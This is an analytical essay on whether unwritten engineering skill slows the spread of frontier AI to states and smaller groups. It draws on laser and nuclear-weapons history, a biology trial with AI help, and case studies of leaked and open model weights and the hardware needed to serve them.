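# Tacit know-how and the spread of frontier AI to states and smaller actors

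## What tacit know-how is and what it would have to slow down

Tacit know-how is skill that people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot fully write down. Codified knowledge is recorded in papers, code, documents or other files, and anyone can copy it without help from the people who produced it. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because the most expensive AI projects produce a file. A frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable that exist at the time) is stored as a very large set of numbers, which a thief can copy. But if building and using such models takes tacit know-how, a state, firm or criminal group could get the file, or the written methods, and still be some way behind the developer.

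The idea of tacit know-how comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His usual example, given in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist can keep her balance even if she has no idea how she does it, or a wrong idea. Similarly, medical students can learn the symptoms of every disease from a textbook, but they can't use that knowledge to diagnose patients until they have practised at the bedside. Polanyi argued that people can teach these skills without fully putting them into words, but only because the pupil discovers through his own effort something the teacher could not tell him.

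### Collins's laser study

Polanyi wrote mostly about what goes on in one person. The sociologist Harry Collins offers better evidence on how a technology spreads. His paper *The TEA Set* (1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it early in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique on.

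Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was plenty to read by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. He heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both failed.

The papers often left out mundane details. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described how a builder working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode. Another laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, came away thinking the machining had to be very precise,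 and found the job impossible. A second British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Even the people giving the advice did not know which details mattered; one builder told Collins he had four contradictory theories of how the device operated.

Collins's study is small and covers one device, and he chose a new, experimental field partly because unwritten knowledge would be easy to see there. The lack of contact also did not shut outsiders out permanently. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians on the more advanced design, and Collins allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. Some of the difficulty was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article always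 includes enough to prove that the work was done, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it.

Collins later decided that he had been lumping different things together. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he split tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- relational, which people could describe if someone went to the trouble;
- somatic, which is in the body, like balance on a bicycle;
- collective, which belongs to a society or group, like the rules of a language or the sense of how to ride in traffic.

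Relational knowledge is the weak kind of tacit knowledge. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping it secret, or the expert may not have realised that the novice needs to be told. Much of what the laser builders lacked was of this sort. Until someone writes it down, the novice still has to get it from a person who knows it.

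### How a frontier model is made and used

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, which are called weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of training six models that anyone may download. The largest has about 375 billion weights. It is less capable than the strongest commercial models, but its developers went through the usual stages of training.

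In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, and each error leads to a small correction of the weights. K2's largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in this stage, which used most of the project's computing power. A shorter stage followed, with longer documents and about 1.9 trillion tokens that were chosen more carefully. Post-training then turns the text predictor into something people can use. The K2 engineers used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of the model for search, tool use, scientific reasoning and two other areas. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The engineers then merged the copies into one model and finished by training it on worked examples.

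The result is a 758-gigabyte file. Running the model, which is called inference, needs far less hardware than training it. One eight-chip server of the type the K2 Team used has about 1,130 gigabytes of chip memory, enough to hold the file. Training a frontier model typically occupies thousands of chips for weeks to months, according to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026). The gap is just as wide for small models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, needed 384 high-end chips for nearly a month to pretrain a model with three billion weights, as it recounts in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). A model of about that size runs on consumer hardware.

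### What the engineers know

During training, engineers watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model is predicting. It should fall smoothly, but sometimes it jumps, and someone has to decide what to do.

The K2 Team had put part of that decision into code. A program checked the loss every thirty minutes and, if it crossed certain thresholds, restarted the run from a recent saved copy, or checkpoint. Near step 199,555 of the largest model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from step 199,500 repeatedly, and the loss kept spiking at nearly the same place. Going back another 3,500 steps got the run past that point. The problem recurred a little later, and the run restarted from a single checkpoint more than forty times before a deeper rollback resolved it. The team had deliberately left this case out of the program. When a run keeps failing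 at one spot, an engineer decides how far back to go.

One reason not to write a rule for that too is that nobody has a complete one. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the cause of the spikes in large pretraining runs as an open problem, and *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) notes that the common remedies do not necessarily identify the mechanism responsible. The laser builders similarly had a practice that worked but no settled explanation of why.

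Hugging Face's experience is closer to Polanyi's bedside example. Its engineers switched to different data-loading software, noticed that the loss curve looked noisier, and remembered a shuffling bug they had chased a few years earlier. They checked and found a similar fault. A worse problem surfaced after a trillion tokens, when the loss looked fine but the model was scoring below its smaller predecessor at the same point in training. The engineers had split the model across pairs of chips, and both chips in each pair had started from the same random seed. They fixed the bug and restarted the whole run. They had caught the problem by comparing the model with saved checkpoints from the earlier one, and a newcomer with identical code but no earlier run would not have had that warning.

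Most of this is relational in Collins's sense. The seed bug, for example, takes a line or two of code to fix, and Hugging Face has now described it publicly. Some of it looks collective, such as a team's shared sense of which experiments deserve scarce chips or when a curve is good enough to leave alone. Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year. Little of it is somatic, since very little in AI engineering depends on manual skill.

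That mix weakens the case for tacit know-how as a lasting barrier, because relational knowledge is steadily being written down. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single loss spike in the entire pretraining run and credits the team's monitoring and the fixes it guided. In one test described in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, a new monitor detected a planted fault about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. The K2 Team has published hundreds of intermediate checkpoints, so a newcomer with nothing to compare its own run against can now use those. Hugging Face believes that two or three people with enough computing power could pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3 today. Yet even with much of this literature available, the K2 engineers rolled their largest run back to an earlier checkpoint forty times.

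### The claim, and who it is about

How much of this skill an actor needs depends on what it wants to do with a model. There are four possible aims:

- to run a given model as it stands;
- to adapt it, for instance by training it further on new data or by stripping out its safety behaviour;
- to reproduce it, that is, to build an equal;
- to advance, that is, to build something better.

Someone who only wants to run a finished model doesn't need to know how far to roll back a failing training run. The weights already reflect the engineers' good decisions, so anyone who copies the file benefits from those decisions without being able to make them. The same skill could matter a great deal to someone trying to reproduce the model or develop a more advanced one.

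The actors differ as well. A state with its own AI laboratories, such as China, already employs people who have worked on large training runs, so it lacks at most some specific know-how. A state or firm without such laboratories may have money and even chips, but nobody who has seen a large run go wrong. A small group, such as a criminal gang, has few people and little hardware. Because these classes are rough, two small groups could face different obstacles if one had an excellent engineer and the other had a large budget. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) instead classifies threat actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

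The claim that tacit know-how slows the spread of frontier AI can then be set out in steps.

1. Some of the skill needed to build, change or use a frontier model is unwritten.
2. Stealing or leaking files does not carry that skill along with them.
3. An actor without the skill has to acquire it, either through practice, which takes time, or from people who already have it.
4. Therefore the capability spreads more slowly than the copying of a file would suggest.

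Scholars of weapons programmes, including Carrigan (2007) in *Learning to build the bomb*, have long made this argument about nuclear arms. A rival school holds that frontier AI will spread whatever anyone does. The argument's first step could be true of reproducing a model but nearly false of running one. Its fourth step doesn't say how long the delay would last, though the delay's value depends mostly on its length. Six months might be plenty of time to fix the software flaws a stolen model could exploit, but far too little to change the balance between two states.

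### Secrecy, money and computing power

Three other barriers also cause an actor that has the file or the recipe to lag, and their effects are easy to mistake for a lack of tacit know-how. Collins (2001) made part of this distinction by separating experiments that fail for lack of the right equipment or specimens from those that fail for lack of knowledge that passes only through personal contact.

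Secrecy is the hardest to separate from tacit know-how, because Collins counts secrets as relational tacit knowledge. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, discusses how blurred the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge becomes there. When the concern is theft, it makes more sense to keep secrets and tacit know-how apart. An unpublished training trick that fits on one page is a secret, and a thief who photographs the page has it. If a thief took every document a laboratory owned and had the same chips and budget, anything the thief still could not do would be due to missing tacit know-how.

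Money and computing power are hard to separate from skill in practice because they can be turned into it. A programme can use money to hire people who have done the work before, and computing power to give its engineers practice. A laboratory that can do only one large run a year has only one chance a year to learn from its mistakes. When a programme short of chips falls behind, the shortage may be the whole explanation, or it may also have left the engineers inexperienced. More chips would fix the inexperience only after the engineers had spent some time using them.

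## Nuclear and biological weapons programmes

The claim that know-how slows the spread of a technology comes largely from the study of nuclear weapons. In 1945 the US government published the principle of the simpler kind of atomic bomb, and by then Soviet intelligence had a detailed description of the more complicated kind. Yet every country that has since built a bomb has needed years to do it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article that a lack of skill was part of the reason. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*.

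An atomic bomb works by suddenly bringing together enough fissile material (the right type of uranium or plutonium) to sustain a growing chain reaction. In an implosion bomb, a shell of explosives does this by squeezing the material evenly from all sides. Some physicists on the wartime American project thought designing a bomb would be easy once they had the material. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, believed that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Much of the extra work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and firing the detonators at almost the same instant.

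### What the weapon designers knew

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them from Los Alamos or Livermore. The designers had simulation programs of 100,000 to a million lines of code and some of the fastest computers in the world. But the programs left out some of the physics, so designers adjusted them to match the results of test explosions. They considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. Instruments placed inside a bomb would have stopped it from working, so designers could measure the size of the explosion but not each step that led to it. Several different models could therefore fit the same result.

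Nuclear weapon designers relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a computer program to trust and which small changes to a weapon mattered. In the late 1980s they handled 150 to 200 queries a month, for each weapon system, about parts with a nick or scratch. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't, because the knowledge was "too dynamic". A newcomer with the right background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee thought the country had about fifty good designers.

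The interviewees had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, since most of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and judgement depended on testing. However, the minority who favoured a ban did not dispute its importance. Neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had some interest in claiming that their programs were enough. A bigger limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons, in which a small error can ruin the explosion. The physics of a larger, cruder bomb tolerates larger errors. The interviews are therefore better evidence about improving on the best existing weapons than about building a first one.

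### The Soviet copy

For first bombs, MacKenzie and Spinardi turned to the history of national programmes. They give these dates for the five earliest:

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Extensive contact with an earlier bomb team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
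| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

The Soviet programme is the strongest test because its team had a design but nobody who had built a bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb, whose core he had worked on at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, received the material later that year. His team had its own ideas but decided that copying the American design would be safer. Stalin gave the project very high priority.

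Khariton had to justify asking for 70 people to staff the design laboratory, and he turned out to need many times that number. By his account, Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work, and Soviet scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. They struggled most with the engineering, particularly with making large, uniform castings of explosive and detonating them evenly. In 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to take charge of the engineering. The team took four years to build the bomb after receiving the design, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to produce the original.

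It is hard to know how much of the four years was due to missing skill. The Soviet Union also had to create a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, and even a perfectly trained design team would have had to wait for the plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they cannot draw any conclusion of the form "it takes x months or years" to design a weapon, because nearly every programme had to make its own fissile material. The repeated experiments are also ambiguous evidence of missing skill, since a careful team would check stolen figures even if it understood them completely. Espionage did save some effort, because the Soviet team knew which approach had worked and so pursued fewer alternatives in parallel than the Americans had.

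The British programme suggests even more strongly that a lack of skill was not the main constraint. More than twenty members of the British mission, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory so that Britain could copy the same bomb. Britain still took a year longer than the Soviet Union, although it should have been quicker if contact with experienced people mattered most. It was slower partly because it had fewer resources for producing fissile material and because other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff.

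Still, the Los Alamos veterans had gaps in their knowledge. They could list the bomb's components clearly, but they had not worked on all of them, and no veteran knew how to make a crucible for molten plutonium. They never found a way to stop the blocks of explosive from shrinking unevenly in their moulds, so they filled the spaces with adhesive tape. Early plans for a British atomic research establishment had allowed for fewer than 400 staff to work on both reactors and weapons. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

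### Programmes that had material or equipment

The Livermore laboratory's early history comes closer to separating the effect of skill from that of material. Livermore opened in September 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents and the American stock of fissile material, but few of its staff had designed a nuclear weapon. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, fizzled, and the first explosion was so weak that it left the bomb's tower standing. The laboratory did not have a successful test until March 1955. But its designers had deliberately avoided repeating Los Alamos's work and used an unusual uranium compound, so copying an existing design might have gone better.

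Pakistan did try to copy an existing bomb design. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article giving his own views in a CIA journal, cites news reports that China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. He thinks this did little to speed up the programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build a bomb. US officials also said that Pakistan spent several years mastering implosion from a proven design. If the reports are accurate, Pakistan is the best evidence that a lack of skill can delay a programme by years even when an actor has both the design and the material. But both governments kept the matter secret, so the evidence is much thinner than for the Soviet case.

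Iraq had neither a gift of bomb material nor a proven design, but it was good at buying equipment and software. From the mid-1970s it acquired weapons-related computer programs, furnaces suitable for casting uranium, a press for shaping explosives and high-speed cameras for studying implosions. By 1991 it had produced at least five bomb designs, which a leading American designer judged "all primitive", and it had not settled on a practical one. A shortage of skilled people hampered the design work and uranium production. Lack of material was again part of the reason Iraq had no bomb, because an Israeli air raid in 1981 had disabled the reactor that may have been meant to supply plutonium.

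Sometimes the missing knowledge is trivial once someone has found it. Carrigan describes how Iranian centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, kept destroying themselves for no obvious reason. The technicians had been assembling them with bare hands, and traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance the rotors. The engineers worked this out for themselves after losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks. Carrigan also finds that successful programmes rarely recruited foreign weapon scientists. They usually sent their own people abroad to train, often in civilian nuclear laboratories, and then brought them home.

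Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme rather than stopping it. A programme without this knowledge will probably fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to respond. He also points out that the need for skill can shrink as manufacturers build it into equipment. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Now a laboratory buys a machine and trains its staff to use it.

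### Could anyone uninvent the bomb?

If part of the craft of making nuclear weapons exists only in people, it can be lost when they die. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that after a long enough break in design and production, perhaps two generations, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented. People could still make them again, but old documents and leftover parts would not be enough to copy from, so they would have to reinvent much of the craft, perhaps slowly enough for intelligence agencies to notice.

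The two sociologists qualified this claim heavily. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which makes it easier to commit money and people to building one. Engineers in nuclear power and conventional explosives already have some of the skills needed. The hydrogen bomb also seems to have depended less on tacit knowledge than the atomic bomb did, since three of the four countries that followed the United States in developing both moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than it had.

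They were least sure about crude weapons. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), they wrote that their research did not rule out a crude device being built fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. In the Nth Country Experiment, Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons background to design a credible bomb from unclassified sources (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). They succeeded, but only on paper, which Los Alamos had found to be the easier part. More recent work on disarmament treats skill as one element among several. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) argues that making disarmament hard to reverse requires dismantling the whole system of materials, institutions and competencies that supports the weapons.

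### Biological weapons

Biological weapons ought to show the importance of skill more clearly than nuclear weapons do, because they require nothing as hard to produce as plutonium. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) that the main obstacles are intangible. Her 2015 book of the same title developed the case at length, drawing on interviews with former weapons scientists. Living organisms change over time and react to how people handle them. A team that can grow a small sample may lose a larger batch to contamination, and skill with one microbe may not carry over to another.

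The Soviet Union had the largest programme, which by her account lasted about sixty years and cost an estimated $35 billion. Its scientists turned several familiar disease agents into weapons, but their work on engineered agents, the programme's main focus in its last two decades, never got past the exploratory stage. On a much smaller scale, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo spent six years and about $10 million trying to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, and failed at every stage.

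Aum may have lacked suitable material as well as skill. *Pathogen proliferation threats from the former Soviet bioweapons complex* uses the cult's failure to show that obtaining a virulent strain is itself difficult. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own explanation also includes management, politics and secrecy. Secrecy restricts who may talk to whom, which stops a programme's scientists from learning from one another. A state can employ thousands of experts and still organise them badly, so the Soviet programme is weak evidence about know-how alone.

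Scholars in this field also disagree about whether new technology is lowering the barrier. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, think information and communications technology has partly eroded it, but they warn that neglecting tacit knowledge distorts perceptions of the threat. In a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarised, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley maintained that new tools, including AI, do not remove the barrier because using them takes new expertise.

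### A laboratory trial with AI help

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could make up for missing bench skill. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Participants received only safety training and had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

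Five tasks together modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference well within chance.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. In the other tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached each intermediate step, with few exceptions. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and a novice would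 struggle to notice these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique instead of describing it in writing.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. So few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It tested only novices, so it gives no evidence about people who already have some training, and a forum post, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, objects that novices are the wrong group to study. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the figures as a worst case. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were easier than in real life.

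More than half of the novices who had internet access but no AI succeeded at cell culture in eight weeks without a mentor. The researchers had expected the task to be hard, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Tacit knowledge was a serious obstacle in some parts of the work and a modest one in others, and the experts had not predicted which.

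### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some of this applies well to AI. Weapon designers and AI engineers both work with theories that do not fully predict results, and both learn from expensive full-scale attempts that few people see. A new AI laboratory with a rival's documents and plenty of chips could still go wrong as Livermore did. Once one laboratory has built a successful model, others also know that it can be done, as they did after the first atomic test.

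The nuclear record is relevant to reproducing or advancing a frontier model, but has little bearing on running a stolen one. Each bomb requires its own fissile material and precisely machined parts, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees worried that two bombs built to the same design might behave differently. A copied model file, however, is identical to the original. If Fuchs had been able to give Soviet officials a working bomb that they could duplicate at will, the four years of work would have been unnecessary.

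Errors are also easier to find in software. A nuclear test destroys the instruments closest to it and costs too much to repeat often. Engineers can restart a failing training run from an earlier checkpoint, as the K2 Team did, and test many ideas on small models first. This should help them acquire skill faster, although faults that appear only in the largest runs are still very expensive to learn about.

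These differences matter for proposals to control AI as governments have controlled nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) raises three objections to this approach. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology's most important use is in weapons. Second, AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them in large numbers and rivals may eventually make their own. Third, a somewhat weaker AI model is still useful, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't.

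Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy at Longview Philanthropy, had earlier drawn a more hopeful lesson in the magazine Asterisk. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, even though the basic knowledge spread quickly and countries as poor as North Korea have succeeded. Robichaud attributes the low number to security guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against acquiring the bomb. The controls were weak at first and took about three decades to strengthen. He thinks computing power is the likeliest place to apply similar pressure to AI, but accepts that the analogy can quickly break down.

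His history shows that a powerful technology need not spread everywhere. But it also weakens the nuclear evidence that tacit know-how limits spread, because on his account most countries without a bomb decided not to build one, including many that could have. A lack of skill can't explain why a country never tried. Policymakers can't count on the same restraint with AI, since firms and governments want capable models for ordinary work and would give up a great deal by going without them.

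## Leaked model weights and what it takes to run and adapt them

Running a model from a copied file of weights takes hardware, software and some skill. How much of each is needed depends on the model's design and on how many people or programs will use it at once.

### Two early leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta had already published a paper describing the architecture and code for running the models, so the weights were the only important part outsiders lacked.

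Meta's code was written for data-centre chips, and the largest model needed eight of them. On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest model on a MacBook. The program stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which cut the file from about 13 gigabytes to about 4. Within days another programmer ran the same model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, at about ten seconds per token. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest model they had trained to follow instructions. The training took three hours on eight data-centre chips, and the whole project cost less than $600.

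The second leaked model took even less work to use. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Its 70 billion weights were already compressed into the format that llama.cpp uses, and within days people were running it at home on machines with a lot of memory or a pair of gaming graphics cards. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an old Mistral model. Mistral had built it by retraining Meta's Llama 2, whose architecture and weights had been public since the previous July. Hobbyists soon converted the compressed file back to a 16-bit format so that ordinary training tools could handle it, but this could not restore the precision lost in compression.

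Both cases are weak evidence about a stolen frontier model today. The models were small enough for hardware that people already owned, and nobody had to work out how they were put together. Gerganov's program took skill to write, but once he put it online, other people could run the model without that skill.

### What a holder needs besides the weights

A more demanding case came in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that K3 beat earlier open-weight models in British and American government tests of hacking ability but fell well short of the best closed models. Because anyone may download K3, several organisations have published what they needed to run it. Someone who stole a closed model of the same size would need the same things, but some would be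 harder to get.

| Requirement | For Kimi K3 | For a stolen closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and configuration | Public | Secret, though partly visible in the weights |
| Tokenizer, which turns text into numbers | Public | Secret, but a small file that a thief might copy too |
| Serving software, which runs the model | Public | Public for familiar designs, scarce for new ones |
| Accelerators (AI chips) with fast links | Rentable | Rentable, with some risk of discovery |
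| Engineers | For hire | For hire for familiar designs, scarce for new ones |
| Tools around the model, such as search | Public | Public substitutes exist but may fit less well |

The weights reveal part of the architecture. They are stored as named arrays of numbers, and an engineer can use the names and sizes to count the layers and work out roughly how they connect. Other settings are usually in a separate configuration file. For example, most layers of K3, a mixture-of-experts model, contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for any one token. An engineer with only the weights could count the 896 experts but would have to guess that 16 should run for each token.

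Serving software loads the weights, divides them among the chips and handles requests. Two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, are free. Their developers have little to add when a new model resembles an older one, as K3's predecessor did. K3 was much harder to support, as LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains. Most of K3's layers use a new form of attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. Ordinary attention stores some data for each token and never changes it, so the software can safely reuse it for other requests that start with the same text. K3's new layers keep one fixed-size summary and overwrite it at every token, so engineers had to rebuild much of the software's memory management.

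The developers also had help that a thief wouldn't get. According to vLLM (2026), Moonshot told them about the architecture before releasing the weights and contributed the first working version of the vLLM code. NVIDIA and AMD engineers wrote code for their own chips. Baseten, a cloud company, received the weights early and worked with the vLLM and SGLang teams to run unreleased versions of their software. This work was under way when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, eleven days before it released the weights.

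Mistakes in this kind of software can be hard to notice. An early version of one SGLang component recomputed a value with a slightly different formula. The output looked right, but the model's internal state slowly drifted from the correct values. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set of public instructions, warns that two settings on AMD chips can conflict and corrupt the output without producing an error. The SGLang engineers could check their work against a simpler method that used more memory. A thief with only the weights would have no such reference, except perhaps the answers the developer's public service gives to the same questions.

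An unfamiliar architecture would be much less of an obstacle if the thief also copied the developer's serving code. The code might need changes to run on different chips, but it would show most of how the model works.

The programs that let a model search the web, run code or keep track of a long task can also cause problems. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) warns that the model's output may become highly unstable if these programs fail to return its earlier reasoning to it at each turn. Most standard client software silently drops the field that contains this reasoning. Somebody who knows about the problem can fix it with a line or two of code. Knowing that the reasoning must be returned is relational knowledge in Collins's sense. Moonshot has written it down, but a thief who stole a closed model might have to discover the equivalent detail by trial and error.

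### How much hardware one copy needs

The first constraint on hardware is memory. The weights take up roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. For K3's 2.8 trillion weights:

- at 8 bits, or one byte, per weight: 2.8 trillion × 1 = 2.8 terabytes;
- at 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight: 2.8 trillion × 0.5 = 1.4 terabytes.

A server with eight NVIDIA H200 accelerators, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has about 1.1 terabytes in total. The 8-bit version would need three of these servers and the 4-bit version would need two, not counting working memory.

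Moonshot trained K3 to work at 4-bit precision and released it in that format. At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, but Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) gives a measured download size of 1.56 terabytes. The download is larger partly because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. Two servers can still hold the model, with about 0.7 terabytes of memory left over. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) gives instructions for running it on two servers joined by a fast InfiniBand connection.

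All of K3's experts have to be in memory, because any of them might be needed for the next token. Only about 104 billion weights are used for each token, so K3 needs the memory of a very large model but the processing power of a much smaller one.

The leftover memory fills up quickly when the model is in use. K3 stores about 27 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 2.7 gigabytes. When the model is divided among chips in the usual way, every chip keeps its own copy of that data. This is one reason the recommended hardware is well above the minimum. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists 32 H200s for a single copy of the model, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators with fast links between them.

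Getting a single copy of K3 running can be cheap. On 28 July, the day after its release, the chip-rental company Hyperstack ran it on 32 older H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, in four servers connected by ordinary Ethernet. The chips cost $2 each per hour, or $64 an hour in total, at a spot rate that lets Hyperstack take the machines back when it needs them. Hyperstack estimates that a customer who follows its guide can have the model running in about 52 minutes for $55, most of it for the time spent downloading. The company has an interest in making this look easy, but it published its logs and commands.

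The system was slow, however, producing 5.8 tokens a second for one user. An AI agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to complete a task would need nearly five hours and about $300 of computing time. Hyperstack notes that the same model reaches 111 tokens a second on newer NVIDIA chips, which can calculate directly in the 4-bit format and have much faster links. Hyperstack couldn't speed up its own system just by renting more H100s, because 32 was the largest number that would divide the model evenly in the arrangement it used.

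A slow system may be good enough for a group that wants to ask a model a few hundred questions. Such a group mostly needs to be able to follow detailed instructions and manage several rented servers. This is true only if somebody has already written the instructions and the software.

### From one copy to thousands of users

Moonshot charges $15 for a million tokens of K3's output. On Hyperstack's cluster, the same output would cost about $3,000 in rent with one user at a time, and about $1,300 with four requests at once, because the chips can share some of the work between requests. A commercial service gets most of its savings from handling far more requests together on better hardware, and skill in serving models matters for achieving those savings.

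In *Kimi K3 from day zero*, the self-funded provider umans describes going from a bare working copy of the model to a commercial service in less than a week. It had no early access to the weights and no help from Moonshot, the model's developer. Within a day it had K3 running on two servers with a total of 16 NVIDIA B200 chips, but the system could safely handle only two AI agents at a time. With four or eight, the memory filled up and the agents stopped making progress.

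The engineers then switched to different serving software and split each conversation's data across all the chips, which gave the same 16 B200s room for about 150 conversations of 150,000 tokens each. Total output still levelled off at about 430 tokens a second, too little to serve 150 agents at once. They also tried two servers with newer B300 chips, which did much better. One server processed incoming text while the other generated replies, and together they handled 64 requests at once, with each user getting at least 32 tokens a second.

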